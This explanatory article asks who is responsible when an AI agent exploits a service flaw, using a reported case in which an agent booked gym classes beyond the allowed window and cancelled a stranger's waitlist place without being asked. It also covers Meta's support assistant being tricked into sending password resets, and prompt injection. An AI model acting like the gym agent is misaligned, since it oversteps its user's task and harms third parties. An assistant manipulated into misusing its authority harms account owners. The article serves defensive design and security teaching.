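# Who is responsible when an AI agent exploits a security flaw in a service: the agent's side or the service owner?

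## What goes wrong when an AI agent uses a service that does not check permissions?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal its user has set. While a chatbot can tell a user when a pilates class starts, an agent can also book it. To do so, the agent must use a computer system whose owner has rules about who may do what. For example, members may book a week ahead and may cancel their own places but not other people's.

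The web page has traditionally done much to keep people within such rules. It shows a member next week's classes but no later ones, and puts a cancel button only beside her own bookings. An agent does not have to use the page. The service usually also has an API (application programming interface), the set of operations it lets other software call directly. If the owner has built a rule into the page but not into the API, the rule does not restrict a program that calls the API.

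When a service lets an agent do something its user has no right to do, the fault may lie with the service owner, meaning whoever runs the website, API or server. But the agent sent the request, so the fault may equally lie on the agent's side, with the user, the agent developer (who makes the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions) or the model developer (who trains the model). A small case from Melbourne shows most of the difficulties in deciding who is responsible.

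### The gym case

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works in the AI business, asked an AI agent to book him places in gym classes that filled up fast. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and Krebs on Security (2026) noted that it is most useful when it has full access to the user's digital life, including email, calendar and chat apps. Bird had already used the set-up for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report.

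The case drew wide attention only on 10 August 2026, when ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported it and quoted the agent's messages. Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, sets out the events in order, based on that report. The agent first found a way to book classes several weeks beyond the gym's normal limit. Bird wrote that it was months, in a blog post from the time titled *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. (Mythos was a stronger model that Anthropic had just announced.) The agent then booked him into classes beyond the limit and reported how it had done so.

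Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the API did not check whether users were authorised to cancel other people's reservations, and that it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third.

Bird asked the agent to reverse the change, but the attempt returned an error, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. The agent apologised for making a live call instead of a dry run, which would have changed nothing. Bird then had it email the supplier of the booking software to report the flaw, and noted that he had to tell it to do this. The email suggested fixes and compared the faulty operations with others on the same API that did enforce permissions.

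The comparison in that email probably explains why the removal was permanent. The supplier did not check permissions for cancelling other people's places, but it seems to have checked them for adding someone else back to the list. The agent could therefore do the harm but not undo it. If the service had checked neither operation, the agent could have repaired the damage.

How far should one believe all this? Bird's post lists the cancelling of other members' reservations among the things the bot "could" do, and does not mention that it had done so. The cancellation itself rests on the messages that ABC News quoted and on Bird's word. He has since deleted the post and turned down an interview with the BBC. The software company declined to discuss security matters, which neither confirms nor denies anything, and Anthropic did not reply to the broadcaster. Bird also has something to sell. Information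 Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found that the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion dismissed the story on the ground that he sells AI products to businesses. (His exact position varies with the outlet: the BBC report has him running an AI document company, while ABC News, in Jungco's retelling, has him working for a company that sells such products.)

The suspicion is reasonable, but the story is plausible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the security firm Aikido later got the same model and software to do both things in a simulated gym. The claim that this was Australia's first autonomous cyberattack is less certain. *Week in review* (2026), from AUSCERT, an Australian computer emergency response team, says only that people believe it to be the first known case. Earlier cases may have gone unreported, because an agent that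 quietly got its user a better place in a queue would not normally make the news.

### The parties, and the path of a request

Bird was the user, and Anthropic was the model developer. The agent developer is harder to identify. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, the open-source software that carried out the cancellation in April. But Durnas noted in *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous* that in February 2026 Steinberger was moving to OpenAI and the project was becoming a foundation, so it was still changing hands at the time of the cancellation.

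The service side includes two separate businesses, the gym and its software supplier. The gym decides how early members may book and who may cancel what. The supplier writes the code meant to enforce those rules and runs the API. A gym that rents its booking system can hardly inspect the code. Bird described the supplier as a major one, so the same flaw may well have been in the booking systems of many other gyms.

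The last party is the member who lost a place. This person had no dealings with Bird, OpenClaw or Anthropic, and could not tell whether a stranger's software or a glitch had caused the loss. The loss was slight, but it fell on the only party who had made no choice that contributed to it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, dates the case to 30 April 2026. It names Anthropic and Steinberger as alleged developers, Bird as the one who deployed the system, and the removed member among those harmed. The booking software appears only in a list of implicated systems, and its maker is not listed as a party. An emphasis on the makers of the AI is natural in a register of AI incidents, but a reader who knew the case only from this entry might not think to consider the service owner. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that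 the user, either developer or even the operator of the vulnerable system might be liable, depending on the circumstances.

The request itself passed through most of these hands. In a set-up like Bird's it travels roughly as follows.

1. The user types a message, often in an ordinary chat app such as WhatsApp.
2. OpenClaw, on the user's computer, sends the message to the model, together with the earlier conversation and a description of the tools available.
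3. The model returns text. This may be a reply for the user, or it may be an instruction to use a tool: call this operation, with these values.
4. OpenClaw carries out the instruction. It sends the call over the internet to the supplier's API, along with the credential that identifies the user's account.
5. The supplier's server runs whatever checks its programmers wrote, then changes the database.
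6. The result comes back to OpenClaw, which passes it to the model, and the model produces the next step.

Steps three to six can repeat many times before the user sees anything. The model only produces text, which OpenClaw turns into calls to the gym's system. The server receives only the call and the credential, so Bird's question about the waitlist never reached it.

Steinberger did not blame OpenClaw. He told Information Age that any harness (the software around a model that gives it tools) could have done this, and that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually refuse. The first claim is fair, since step four is much the same in every harness, but it does not settle whether a harness should stop for approval before it sends a call that changes something. The second claim fits poorly with this case. Steinberger said nobody had specified the model, but Bird's post had identified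 it as Opus 4.6, which came from one of the top laboratories.

### Authentication, authorisation and the missing check

What should have happened at step five? An invented request will serve, of the same general kind as the one in the gym case. Suppose that a member with account number 1107 has an agent, and the agent sends the booking server this:

`cancelReservation(reservationId: 48213)`

The name before the bracket is the operation. The number 48213 is a parameter, a value in the request that specifies which record, date or amount the operation concerns. The request also carries an access token, a credential that lets software act on a service for a user, within stated limits and for a limited time.

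A well-designed server makes three checks before it cancels a reservation. The first is authentication, which establishes who is making the request. The server reads the token and finds that the request comes from account 1107. The second is input validation, which checks that parameters have an acceptable form, range and meaning. The server confirms that 48213 is a whole number and refers to a reservation for a class that has not yet taken place. The third is authorisation, which determines whether that party may perform this action on this record. The server looks up who holds reservation 48213 and allows the cancellation only if the holder is account 1107 or if account 1107 belongs to a member of the gym's staff.

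If a server doesn't check that a reservation belongs to the account making the request, it will still reject requests that have no login or an invalid reservation number, but it will let anyone with an account cancel anyone else's reservation. Security engineers call this flaw broken object level authorisation (BOLA) or insecure direct object reference (IDOR). A plainer name is "missing authorisation check". In code, the flaw can be as small as one missing condition, so that the server carries out "cancel reservation 48213" instead of "cancel reservation 48213 if it belongs to account 1107".

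Such a flaw can go unnoticed in a working product for years because ordinary use doesn't expose it. The gym's web page sends only the numbers of the member's own reservations, so a permission check would have allowed every request from the page anyway. The flaw shows only when a caller sends the number of someone else's reservation.

Bump.sh's *Leave Gym*, a page of documentation for a gym's API, describes an operation that removes a client from the gym. The caller must present a token and give the client's database number as an integer, and a malformed request gets a validation error. The authorisation rule, given in one sentence, is that only an administrator may remove another client. The page assigns the same error code to callers whom the server does not recognise and callers who lack permission, although the web's conventions provide a separate code for each. Even people who build such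 systems can easily confuse recognising a caller with checking what the caller is permitted to do.

A specification also doesn't guarantee that the server enforces its rules. A caller who reads it knows that only administrators may remove other clients, but an outsider can only find out whether the server's code enforces that rule by trying. Bird's agent tried it on a real person's place. Testers who want to know whether one account can interfere with another ordinarily open two accounts of their own, so that a missing check doesn't harm anyone else.

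The early bookings came from a somewhat different fault. When the agent booked a class far in advance, the reservation was Bird's own and involved no other member's record. The server failed to check the date against the gym's booking window. Bird calls both problems authorisation flaws, which is loosely right, but this one is closer to a failure of input validation, because the date was well formed though out of range. The harm is also different, because a member can use this fault to book before others can, but not to get into another member's records, as a missing ownership check would allow.

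Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had not created the vulnerability and had simply found it faster than a human would. She is right about the vulnerability, but the member lost their place because the agent went on to exploit it. If the agent had only reported that the check seemed to be missing, the gym would still have had a flaw, but the member would have kept the place. Shafiabady allows for this, since she also called the case a textbook failure of alignment, meaning that the agent's conduct departed from what its user intended. Her two diagnoses are compatible, because the server should have refused the request and the agent should not have sent it.

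### The user's rights and the task scope

Two separate questions therefore apply to every request an agent makes: whether the service's rules allow the user to do this (the user's rights), and whether the user has asked or allowed the agent to do it (the task scope). The task scope is usually much narrower than the user's rights. For example, a gym member has the right to cancel her membership, but an agent she has told to find her a yoga class does not have her permission to cancel it.

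The answers can combine in four ways. A gym member, for example, might ask her agent for a place in this Thursday's class and one in the Christmas class, which the gym has not yet opened for booking.

| What the agent requests | Within the user's rights? | Within the task scope? |
|---|---|---|
| A free place in Thursday's class | Yes | Yes |
| Cancellation of her own Monday class, to even out her week | Yes | No |
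| A place in the Christmas class, ahead of the booking window | No | Yes |
| The phone numbers of the other members on the list | No | No |

Even a service that checked every permission would accept the Monday cancellation, because the member could have made the same request herself. An agent that followed her instructions exactly would still make the Christmas booking, because she asked for it. But neither her request nor the server's acceptance gives her a right to that booking. The rules determine a user's rights, and a server with a missing check allows more than the rules do.

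Bird's early bookings resemble the Christmas class. He wanted places in popular classes, and the agent got them by going past a limit that applied to everyone, including him. It is less clear whether he would have wanted places obtained that way, but the bookings did at least serve the task he had set.

The cancellation fails the first question because an ordinary member has no right to cancel a stranger's place. In its own message, the agent described the check as missing and did not claim that this gave it permission.

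The second question is open to dispute because the reports word Bird's request slightly differently. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) and Jungco both say that Bird asked whether the agent could move him to the top, and the BBC report says he "wondered if" it could move him up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked the agent to move him up, which makes the request an instruction instead of a question.

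Taken literally, "can you move me to the top?" is a question about what is possible, so the task is to answer it without changing the list. The agent's statement that it had "tested" the flaw fits this reading, since it seems to have tried the operation to find out whether it would work. But it did so on a live list, so the test itself cancelled someone's place.

People do not always mean such questions literally. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and an agent that only answered yes to every "can you" question would be of little use. If Bird's question was also a request, he had asked for a result and left the means open. The result was an awkward one to ask for, because the fourth person on a waitlist can become first only if the three ahead leave or fall behind. Unless the gym ran a priority scheme that Bird might have qualified for, the request could hardly succeed without disadvantaging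 someone else. Bird also knew by then that the agent had got round the booking window, so a hostile reader could take his question as an invitation to find another way round.

That reading goes too far, because overtaking someone leaves them in the queue, and this member was removed from it. Bird says he did not intend to cancel anyone's place, and he does not mention another member in any version of the exchange. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, carefully wrote that he "didn't explicitly approve" the removal. It listed ambiguous instructions among the factors that make such behaviour more likely, and linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. That label may not fit exactly, because the objective was first place and Bird ended up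 third. Removing the person at the head of the list moved him up only one position, as removing the person directly in front of him would have done.

So if Bird was asking a question, the removal was outside the task. If he was making a request, he had neither chosen nor ruled out this way of getting the result, but the removal is still better seen as outside the task, because permission to seek a result does not ordinarily include permission to take something from a third person to get it. For example, someone who sends a friend ahead to see about a better place in a queue does not expect the friend to send the first person home.

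## Which checks can only the service make?

The supplier's server could have refused the cancellation whatever Bird meant by his question to his agent, because it had a record of who held the place and could identify whose account the request came from. The agent could have declined to send the request, but that would have protected the waitlist from only one caller, while the server could refuse the same request from everyone.

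### Rules in the page and rules on the server

A booking page that greys out classes more than a week away runs on the member's own computer. The supplier wrote the page but can't control what happens once the browser has loaded it. Most browsers let users see the requests a page sends, and a program can resend a request with a different date. The server can't reliably distinguish a date sent by a click on the calendar from one sent by a script or an agent.

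Long before there were AI agents, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, warned against relying on checks in a web page. *Unvalidated Input*, an article on its now-archived wiki, explains that anyone can write a request by hand with a tool as simple as telnet, an old program for sending text to another computer, and ignore what the page's developer intended. Checks in the page make a site faster and easier to use, but they have "no security benefit whatsoever". OWASP added that a surprising number of sites had no other checks.

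The mistake has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security* lists 285 known vulnerabilities under that entry. One, published in October 2026, affects the industrial product RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW. Its server did not properly check requests to schedule special operations, so an attacker with a login and minimal privileges could schedule them on other devices.

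ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* reports that API calls make up 54% of the requests handled by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Many API calls come from the service owners' own pages and apps, which may be why an owner can come to think of an API as private. Until recently, outsiders who called an API directly had to be curious or ill-intentioned, and they needed some skill. An agent may do so only because a direct call is the shortest way to complete a task.

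In Aikido's simulated gym, the one-week booking limit existed only on the website, according to TechRepublic. Such a limit still binds members, who can see it on the page. But an agent that goes straight to the API may never load the page, so it may break the rule without having seen it.

### Input validation in layers

Suppose that a member's agent sends the gym this request:

`bookClass(classId: 731, date: "2026-12-10", places: 1)`

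Invicti's *Input validation errors root of all evil* distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks a value's type and length, from semantic validation, which checks whether the value makes sense in the application. Some semantic checks need only a published limit, but others need the gym's database.

An agent should check the form and type of each value against the API's specification. The date must be a date, and the number of places must be a whole number, but a language model may well write "next Thursday" in a field that accepts only dates. The server must check again because a malformed value may be deliberate, and an attacker's software will not filter out its own attack. MDN's *Input validation* describes attacks in which a site accepts malicious input and inadvertently runs it as code or as a command. OWASP advises owners to define exactly what they will accept, including the type,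 length and permitted characters, since a filter for known bad values will miss some. It also advises decoding each value to its simplest form before checking it, because an unusual encoding can hide malicious content.

Only the service can reliably check that a number is within the allowed range. Minus one is a valid whole number, but nobody can book minus one places in a class. A carelessly written server might respond to such a request by adding a place to the class or issuing a refund. An agent can respect a limit it has read in the documentation, but the limit may have changed since, and other callers may not have read it.

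Only the service can reliably check a booking against its stored data. Class 731 must exist, take place on 10 December and have a free place. The agent can look at the timetable before it books and tell its user if the class is full, but what it reads can go out of date within a second. If two agents each see the last free place and each send a booking, the class can still be overbooked. To prevent this, the server must check the number of places and record the booking as one indivisible step, which agents cannot do from outside.

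Some checks would also require records that an agent ought not to see. To find out who holds a given reservation, the agent would have to look up a stranger's booking, and a gym that allowed this would have a privacy problem. The agent can fetch its own user's reservations and confirm that the reservation number is among them before it cancels anything. That would catch most honest mistakes, such as a wrong digit.

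**Business rules.** The date may be well formed and the class may have plenty of room, and yet the gym may not have opened it for booking. A server can enforce a seven-day window with very little code:

```
if class.startTime is later than serverClock() + 7 days:
    refuse "booking has not opened yet"
```

The time has to come from the server's clock. The agent's computer may be in another time zone, and a caller who could supply today's date could send a false one and book any class in the calendar. An agent that knows the rule can count the days itself and tell its user when booking opens, but it may not know the rule, or that some members get fourteen days.

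The location of such a rule in the server's code also matters. Cornucopia's *Broken Access Controls* reproduces OWASP's advice to enforce a business's particular limits in "domain models", the part of the code that represents things like classes and bookings. The website, the phone app and the API all have to go through that code to make a booking, so the same limit applies to all of them.

An agent's own checks therefore have the same status as checks in a web page. OWASP accepts such checks as long as the server also makes its own, because they help honest users and reduce useless traffic to the server. But these layers might all have failed to protect the member on the waitlist, because that member's reservation number could have passed them all.

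### The ownership check in code

Take again the invented request from account 1107 to cancel reservation 48213, and suppose that the reservation belongs to account 2290. A server without an ownership check might handle the request like this:

```
cancelReservation(request, reservationId):
    caller = accountFromSession(request)
    if caller is missing:
        refuse "please log in"

    reservation = findReservation(reservationId)
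    if reservation is missing:
        refuse "no such reservation"

    delete reservation
```

The code establishes that the caller is account 1107 and then makes no further use of the fact. The repair takes two lines:

```
cancelReservation(request, reservationId):
    caller = accountFromSession(request)
    if caller is missing:
        refuse "please log in"

    reservation = findReservation(reservationId)
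    if reservation is missing:
        refuse "no such reservation"

    if reservation.holder is not caller:
        refuse "you may not cancel this reservation"

    delete reservation
```

Now the server compares the holder in its database, 2290, with the caller, 1107, and refuses.

The check is only as good as the source of the caller's identity. In this code the identity comes from the session, the server's own record that a particular account has logged in, which the server finds by means of the credential sent with the request. A programmer in a hurry might instead let the caller send an account number:

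`cancelReservation(reservationId: 48213, accountId: 2290)`

If the server compares the holder with that number, the two match and the cancellation goes through. But the caller chose the number, so the match shows only that the caller knew or guessed whose reservation it was.

A request may specify which record to act on, but the server must not rely on it to establish who is asking. NetRunSecurity's *OWASP API* advises programmers to use IDs from the session instead of those the client sends. Taken literally, this advice goes too far, because a member with three reservations has to tell the server which one to cancel.

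NetRunSecurity also recommends random IDs, which stop a caller from trying 48214 after 48213 but help little if the service reveals them. Bird's agent removed the person in first place, so it must have had a way to identify that person's reservation, most likely from the API itself.

A rule that let only the holder cancel would be too strict for a real gym. Receptionists cancel bookings for members who telephone, and parents cancel their children's swimming lessons. The condition therefore has to be wider:

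```
allowed = reservation.holder is caller
    or (caller has staff permission "manage bookings"
        and caller works at reservation.gym)
    or caller may act for reservation.holder

if not allowed:
    refuse "you may not cancel this reservation"
```

The server must check every part of this against its own records. If it accepted a parameter such as `role: staff`, any member could get a receptionist's permissions for that request. The workplace condition is easy to forget, but it matters when many gyms share one supplier's system. Without it, a receptionist in Perth could cancel bookings in Melbourne. SecureFlag's *Why Broken Access Control Remains an Enterprise Risk* (2026) describes two formal models for such rules. Role-based access control grants permissions by role, such as "admin" or "user", while attribute-based access control uses characteristics of the user, the record or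 the circumstances. The staff condition here combines them because it depends on both the person's role and their workplace.

A programmer can't tell from the code how a gym's family accounts should work. If a father can cancel his fifteen-year-old daughter's bookings, can she also cancel his squash court? Does the link between their accounts end when she turns eighteen? The gym has to decide, and the server then has to store a record that the people concerned have agreed to, showing who may act for whom.

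The ownership check also restrains an agent much less when it works for a receptionist, who is allowed to cancel any booking at that gym. Access tokens are the right tool for limiting such an agent to some of the receptionist's rights.

### OWASP's ranking, and how common the flaw is

OWASP ranked the missing authorisation check, which it calls broken object level authorisation, first in both the 2019 and 2023 editions of its list of the ten most serious API security risks, according to Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk*. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* gives 2023 as the most recent edition. OWASP also published a top ten in 2025, but it covers web applications in general, according to *Issue 284* of an API security newsletter.

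The 2023 entry, translated into Japanese in coky-t's *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, rates the flaw as widespread, easy to exploit and easy to detect. It says the flaw is common because servers usually don't keep full track of what a client is doing, so they rely on IDs in the request to decide which record to open. OWASP recommends an authorization check in every operation that receives a record's ID and acts on that record. Its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* extends this to every request, whatever its source, and warns that missing one check can be enough to compromise a resource.

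It is harder to determine how many services have the flaw. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on data for more than 2.8 million applications and again ranks broken access control first. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in that category. The category is much broader than missing ownership checks, so the rate for that flaw alone is probably lower, but the list gives no separate figure for it.

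It could just as well be higher. OWASP acknowledges that its data largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically, and automatic tests are poor at finding this flaw. SecureFlag explains that static analysers, which check code without running it, can notice missing input validation but cannot determine whether a user should have access to a record. The flaw is easy to detect only for someone who knows who owns each record. According to Y-Security's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), a tester with two accounts can request one account's record while logged in to the other, and a success code indicates the flaw.

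OWASP's ranking considers how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage follows, as well as how often it occurs. That is why cryptographic failures rank fourth, even though they turned up slightly more often than access control failures, in 3.80% of applications on average. The 3.73% figure for access control failures is best treated as evidence that they are common, not as the chance that a particular gym has one.

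Another warning sign on Y-Security's list is an API that enforces permissions on some operations but not others. Bird's agent described this pattern in its email to the booking supplier. If the description was accurate, the supplier had already written permission checks for other operations, so it could hardly claim that nobody had thought of the problem.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

Large companies make the same kind of mistake. In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets. The assistant was meant to replace human support staff in routine account recovery, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. At the end of May, intruders briefly put pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant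 of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking the assistant into resetting passwords had begun to circulate on Telegram.

The attackers only had to tell the assistant that they wanted to recover an account and give it their own email address.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains why this worked. A user who could not log in could ask the assistant to have a password reset link sent to their email address. The system should have sent the link only if that address matched the one on file for the account. Because of a bug in what Meta called "a separate code path", it did not check this properly and sent the link to the address the person had supplied. The recipient could then set a new password, and could log in unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which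 requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

An attacker's email address would have passed any check of its form. The failure was in comparing it with stored data, a step that in account recovery must also help establish who is asking. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* proposes code that takes the caller's identity from the authenticated session and refuses anyone who does not own the account. That rule is right for a logged-in member, but a person who is locked out has no such session, so the service must rely on something the rightful owner registered earlier. For many Instagram users, that was the stored email address.

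The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The total may be too high. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound, because the owners may have accessed some of the accounts themselves, and it presumably counted the same way elsewhere. Stack Overflow's statement that attackers took control of more than twenty thousand accounts is therefore more certain than Meta's notice justifies.

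Some details are still disputed. A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web found that more users reported losing their accounts the next day. Android Authority relayed a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, known for taking apps apart to see how they work, that intruders had taken one of her accounts despite two-factor authentication. If her claim is true, Meta's explanation is incomplete.

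Meta wrote that the assistant itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". That diagnosis is partly right, because the assistant passed on a request that the receiving code should have refused. But it does not excuse Meta, which ran both the assistant and that code. In the gym case, by contrast, one can argue about whether the agent's side or the service side was more at fault.

Stack Overflow argues that many authorisation checks were never built into software because businesses relied on employees to judge requests before they reached the system. A support worker who saw a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email would have sensed that something was wrong. An AI assistant in the same position became a confused deputy, the security term for a program misled into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

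The argument is persuasive about the general danger, but it overrates support workers, since a good liar can also talk them into resetting a password. It also doesn't fully fit the Meta case. The argument is about checks that everyone had left to human judgement, while Meta's letter describes a check that the software was supposed to make and got wrong.

Stack Overflow has a stronger case when it argues that a better model would not fix the problem. The attacker controls the conversation, so a more capable assistant might refuse more often but could still be fooled by a better story. Comparing two email addresses gives the same result however persuasive the story is. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code path that let it reset accounts. In its letter, Meta promises to repair the address check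 before bringing the tool back, and does not mention changing the model.

### The cost for small businesses

A company the size of Meta can afford to check everything, but it seems harsh to ask the same of a gym with four employees. There is some technical support for this objection. SecureFlag, which sells security training, says no generic library or framework can settle authorisation automatically, because the right answer depends on a business context that only the developers understand. A gym can't simply install a product that works out which parents may cancel which swimming lessons.

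Most of the work is in finding every operation that needs the two extra lines of code, deciding on the exceptions for staff and families, testing the result, and repeating these steps whenever the software changes.

But a small gym usually rents its booking system, and the supplier can build the checks once for all its customers. Unlike a generic library, booking software is designed around reservations, so the supplier can include rules that hardly vary between gyms, such as letting members cancel only their own places. Where gyms do differ, the supplier can provide a setting. The same code can then enforce a seven-day booking window at one gym and a fourteen-day window at another.

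OWASP similarly tells developers, in the list that Cornucopia reproduces, to write access control once, reuse it throughout the application, and deny access by default except to public resources. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* also recommends configuring access control for the whole application rather than writing separate checks in each piece of code. Denying access by default helps a supplier with few programmers. If one of them adds an operation and forgets to write a rule for it, nobody can use it and customers complain the same day, whereas if access were allowed by default, everybody could use it and nothing would draw attention to the mistake.

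One forgotten check in shared software exposes the customers of every gym that rents it. The gym has little bargaining power, but it can ask whether the supplier tests for this flaw and can avoid giving every casual instructor full staff permissions.

The reply also doesn't help a club whose booking page a member wrote as a favour ten years ago. A full security review could easily cost the club more than the occasional lost place in a pilates class. The club might reasonably start with the operations that reveal or change other people's records, and tolerate a poorly enforced booking window for a while. But it can't leave the ownership check to its visitors' agents, because a careful agent can't stop a less careful caller from reading or changing someone else's records.

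## How can a service know what the user allowed the agent to do?

An agent that uses a member's full login passes every ownership check on her records, regardless of what she asked it to do. If it cancels her Monday class without being asked, the server receives only a request from account 1107 to cancel its own reservation.

To refuse such a request, the service needs evidence of what the member allowed, in a form the agent can't alter. This evidence usually comes from delegated authorisation, in which a user gives software limited permission to act for her and the service enforces the limits. Much of the web does this with OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you choose whether to let an app read your calendar.

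### From consent to access token

In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the tokens. The supplier of a gym's booking software might run this server itself or rent it from a specialist. When a member connects an agent to her gym account, the process goes roughly like this.

1. The agent opens the authorisation server's login page in her browser and passes along a list of the permissions it wants.
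2. She logs in on that page, so the agent never sees her password. A consent screen shows her which software is asking and what it wants to do.
3. If she agrees, the authorisation server sends the agent a code that works once and only for a short time. The agent exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The agent sends the token with every call to the booking API, which confirms that the token is genuine and current and that it covers the call.
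5. When the token expires, the agent requests another. It may have a refresh token for this purpose, a longer-lived credential that saves the member from logging in again.

The token's scope lists the kinds of operation the agent may perform, such as reading the timetable or creating a booking. Its audience is the service that should accept it, so the booking API should reject a token meant for a calendar service. Its expiry time limits the damage if someone steals it. This matters because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, *Beyond OAuth*, 2026).

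The member can also revoke her permission before the token expires. But an API that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also points out that revocation does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted and cannot recall information that has already reached someone else.

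### A token for one class

Suppose the member asks her agent to book one class in the week that starts on Monday 7 December 2026. The authorisation server could issue a token with this content:

```
{
  "iss":   "gym-login-server",
  "sub":   "account-1107",
  "act":   { "sub": "booking-agent" },
  "aud":   "gym-booking-api",
  "scope": "timetable:read bookings:create",
  "authorization_details": [{
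      "type": "class_booking",
      "from": "2026-12-07",
      "to":   "2026-12-13",
      "max_bookings": 1
  }],
  "exp":   "2026-12-07 10:15"
}
```

The abbreviations stand for issuer, subject, actor, audience and expiry. A real token would give the expiry time as a number of seconds. It would also carry the authorisation server's digital signature, which lets the API detect any change to the token's values.

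An OAuth extension called token exchange can identify both the user (the subject) and the agent (the actor) in one token. The agent's software presents a token for each to the authorisation server, which returns the combined token. The actor field lets the gym distinguish the agent's calls from the member's own clicks, set stricter limits for agents, and block a misbehaving agent without locking the member out. Without that field, the gym's records would show only that account 1107 had made a booking.

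Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry the details of a particular transaction, in this case the dates and the limit of one booking. Ordinary scopes are much broader. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a scope such as `email.send` does not specify a recipient or a task. Similarly, `bookings:create` alone would let the agent book any number of classes for the member, on any date.

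With this token, the agent could not cancel the Monday class, because the scope covers only reading the timetable and creating bookings. It also could not book the Christmas class, even if the supplier had forgotten to enforce the booking window. It could not remove a stranger from a waitlist either, so a narrow token might have protected the member who lost a place in the gym case, but only if the supplier had enforced the token's limits on the same operation where it failed to check ownership.

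The protection is also easy to lose. Many members would want an agent to be able to cancel their own bookings, and once the scope includes cancellation, only the ownership check protects everyone else. The server therefore has to ask about the token and the user separately:

```
allowed = token is genuine, current and meant for this API
    and token permits this operation with these values
    and token.user may perform this operation on this record
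```

The middle condition matters most for a receptionist's agent. If a member phones to cancel one class, the agent's token can be limited to that reservation number.

A token can state a limit of one booking, but it does not change when the agent uses it, so the server must keep a count. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each of which may also buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. They propose that an agent reserve the single purchase before attempting it, checking the limit and making the reservation in one indivisible step.

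Retries cause a similar problem. If the connection fails after the agent sends a booking, the agent has no confirmation that the booking succeeded. Conventional software can resend the request with the same identifier, so the server can detect the duplicate. But an agent may respond to the failure by choosing another class, and Zhou and Zhang note that the new request may not match the first. The server has to treat the one permitted booking as possibly used until it establishes whether the first request succeeded.

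### The confused deputy

The token still doesn't record why the agent makes a request or whose idea it was. An agent with valid permission from its user may be acting on someone else's instructions. The term for such a program, "confused deputy", comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy recounted it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling it "a nearly true story".

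Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a file in the system directory SYSX, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

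Neither program had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The compiler wrote its output where the customer had asked, and the operating system correctly determined that the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX. But the compiler had one permission for its own statistics and another, from the customer, for the customer's files, and it had no way to specify which one it was using.

The booking server in the gym case resembles the compiler. It had authority over every reservation in the database, and it used that authority on a record the caller chose. An ownership check fixes this by testing the caller's rights as well as the server's.

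Hardy preferred to fix this with capabilities, which are references that identify a thing and carry the authority to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name, and could not have given it one for the billing file unless the customer already had one. A token limited to a single reservation works similarly. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that used this approach all the way from the user to the final service, and noted that combining it with tasks in ordinary language remains unexplored.

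An agent is unusually vulnerable to becoming a confused deputy itself. The compiler's misleading file name came from its customer, but an agent also reads emails, web pages and documents by strangers, any of which may contain instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same stream of words, and may follow both.

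### What the Model Context Protocol requires

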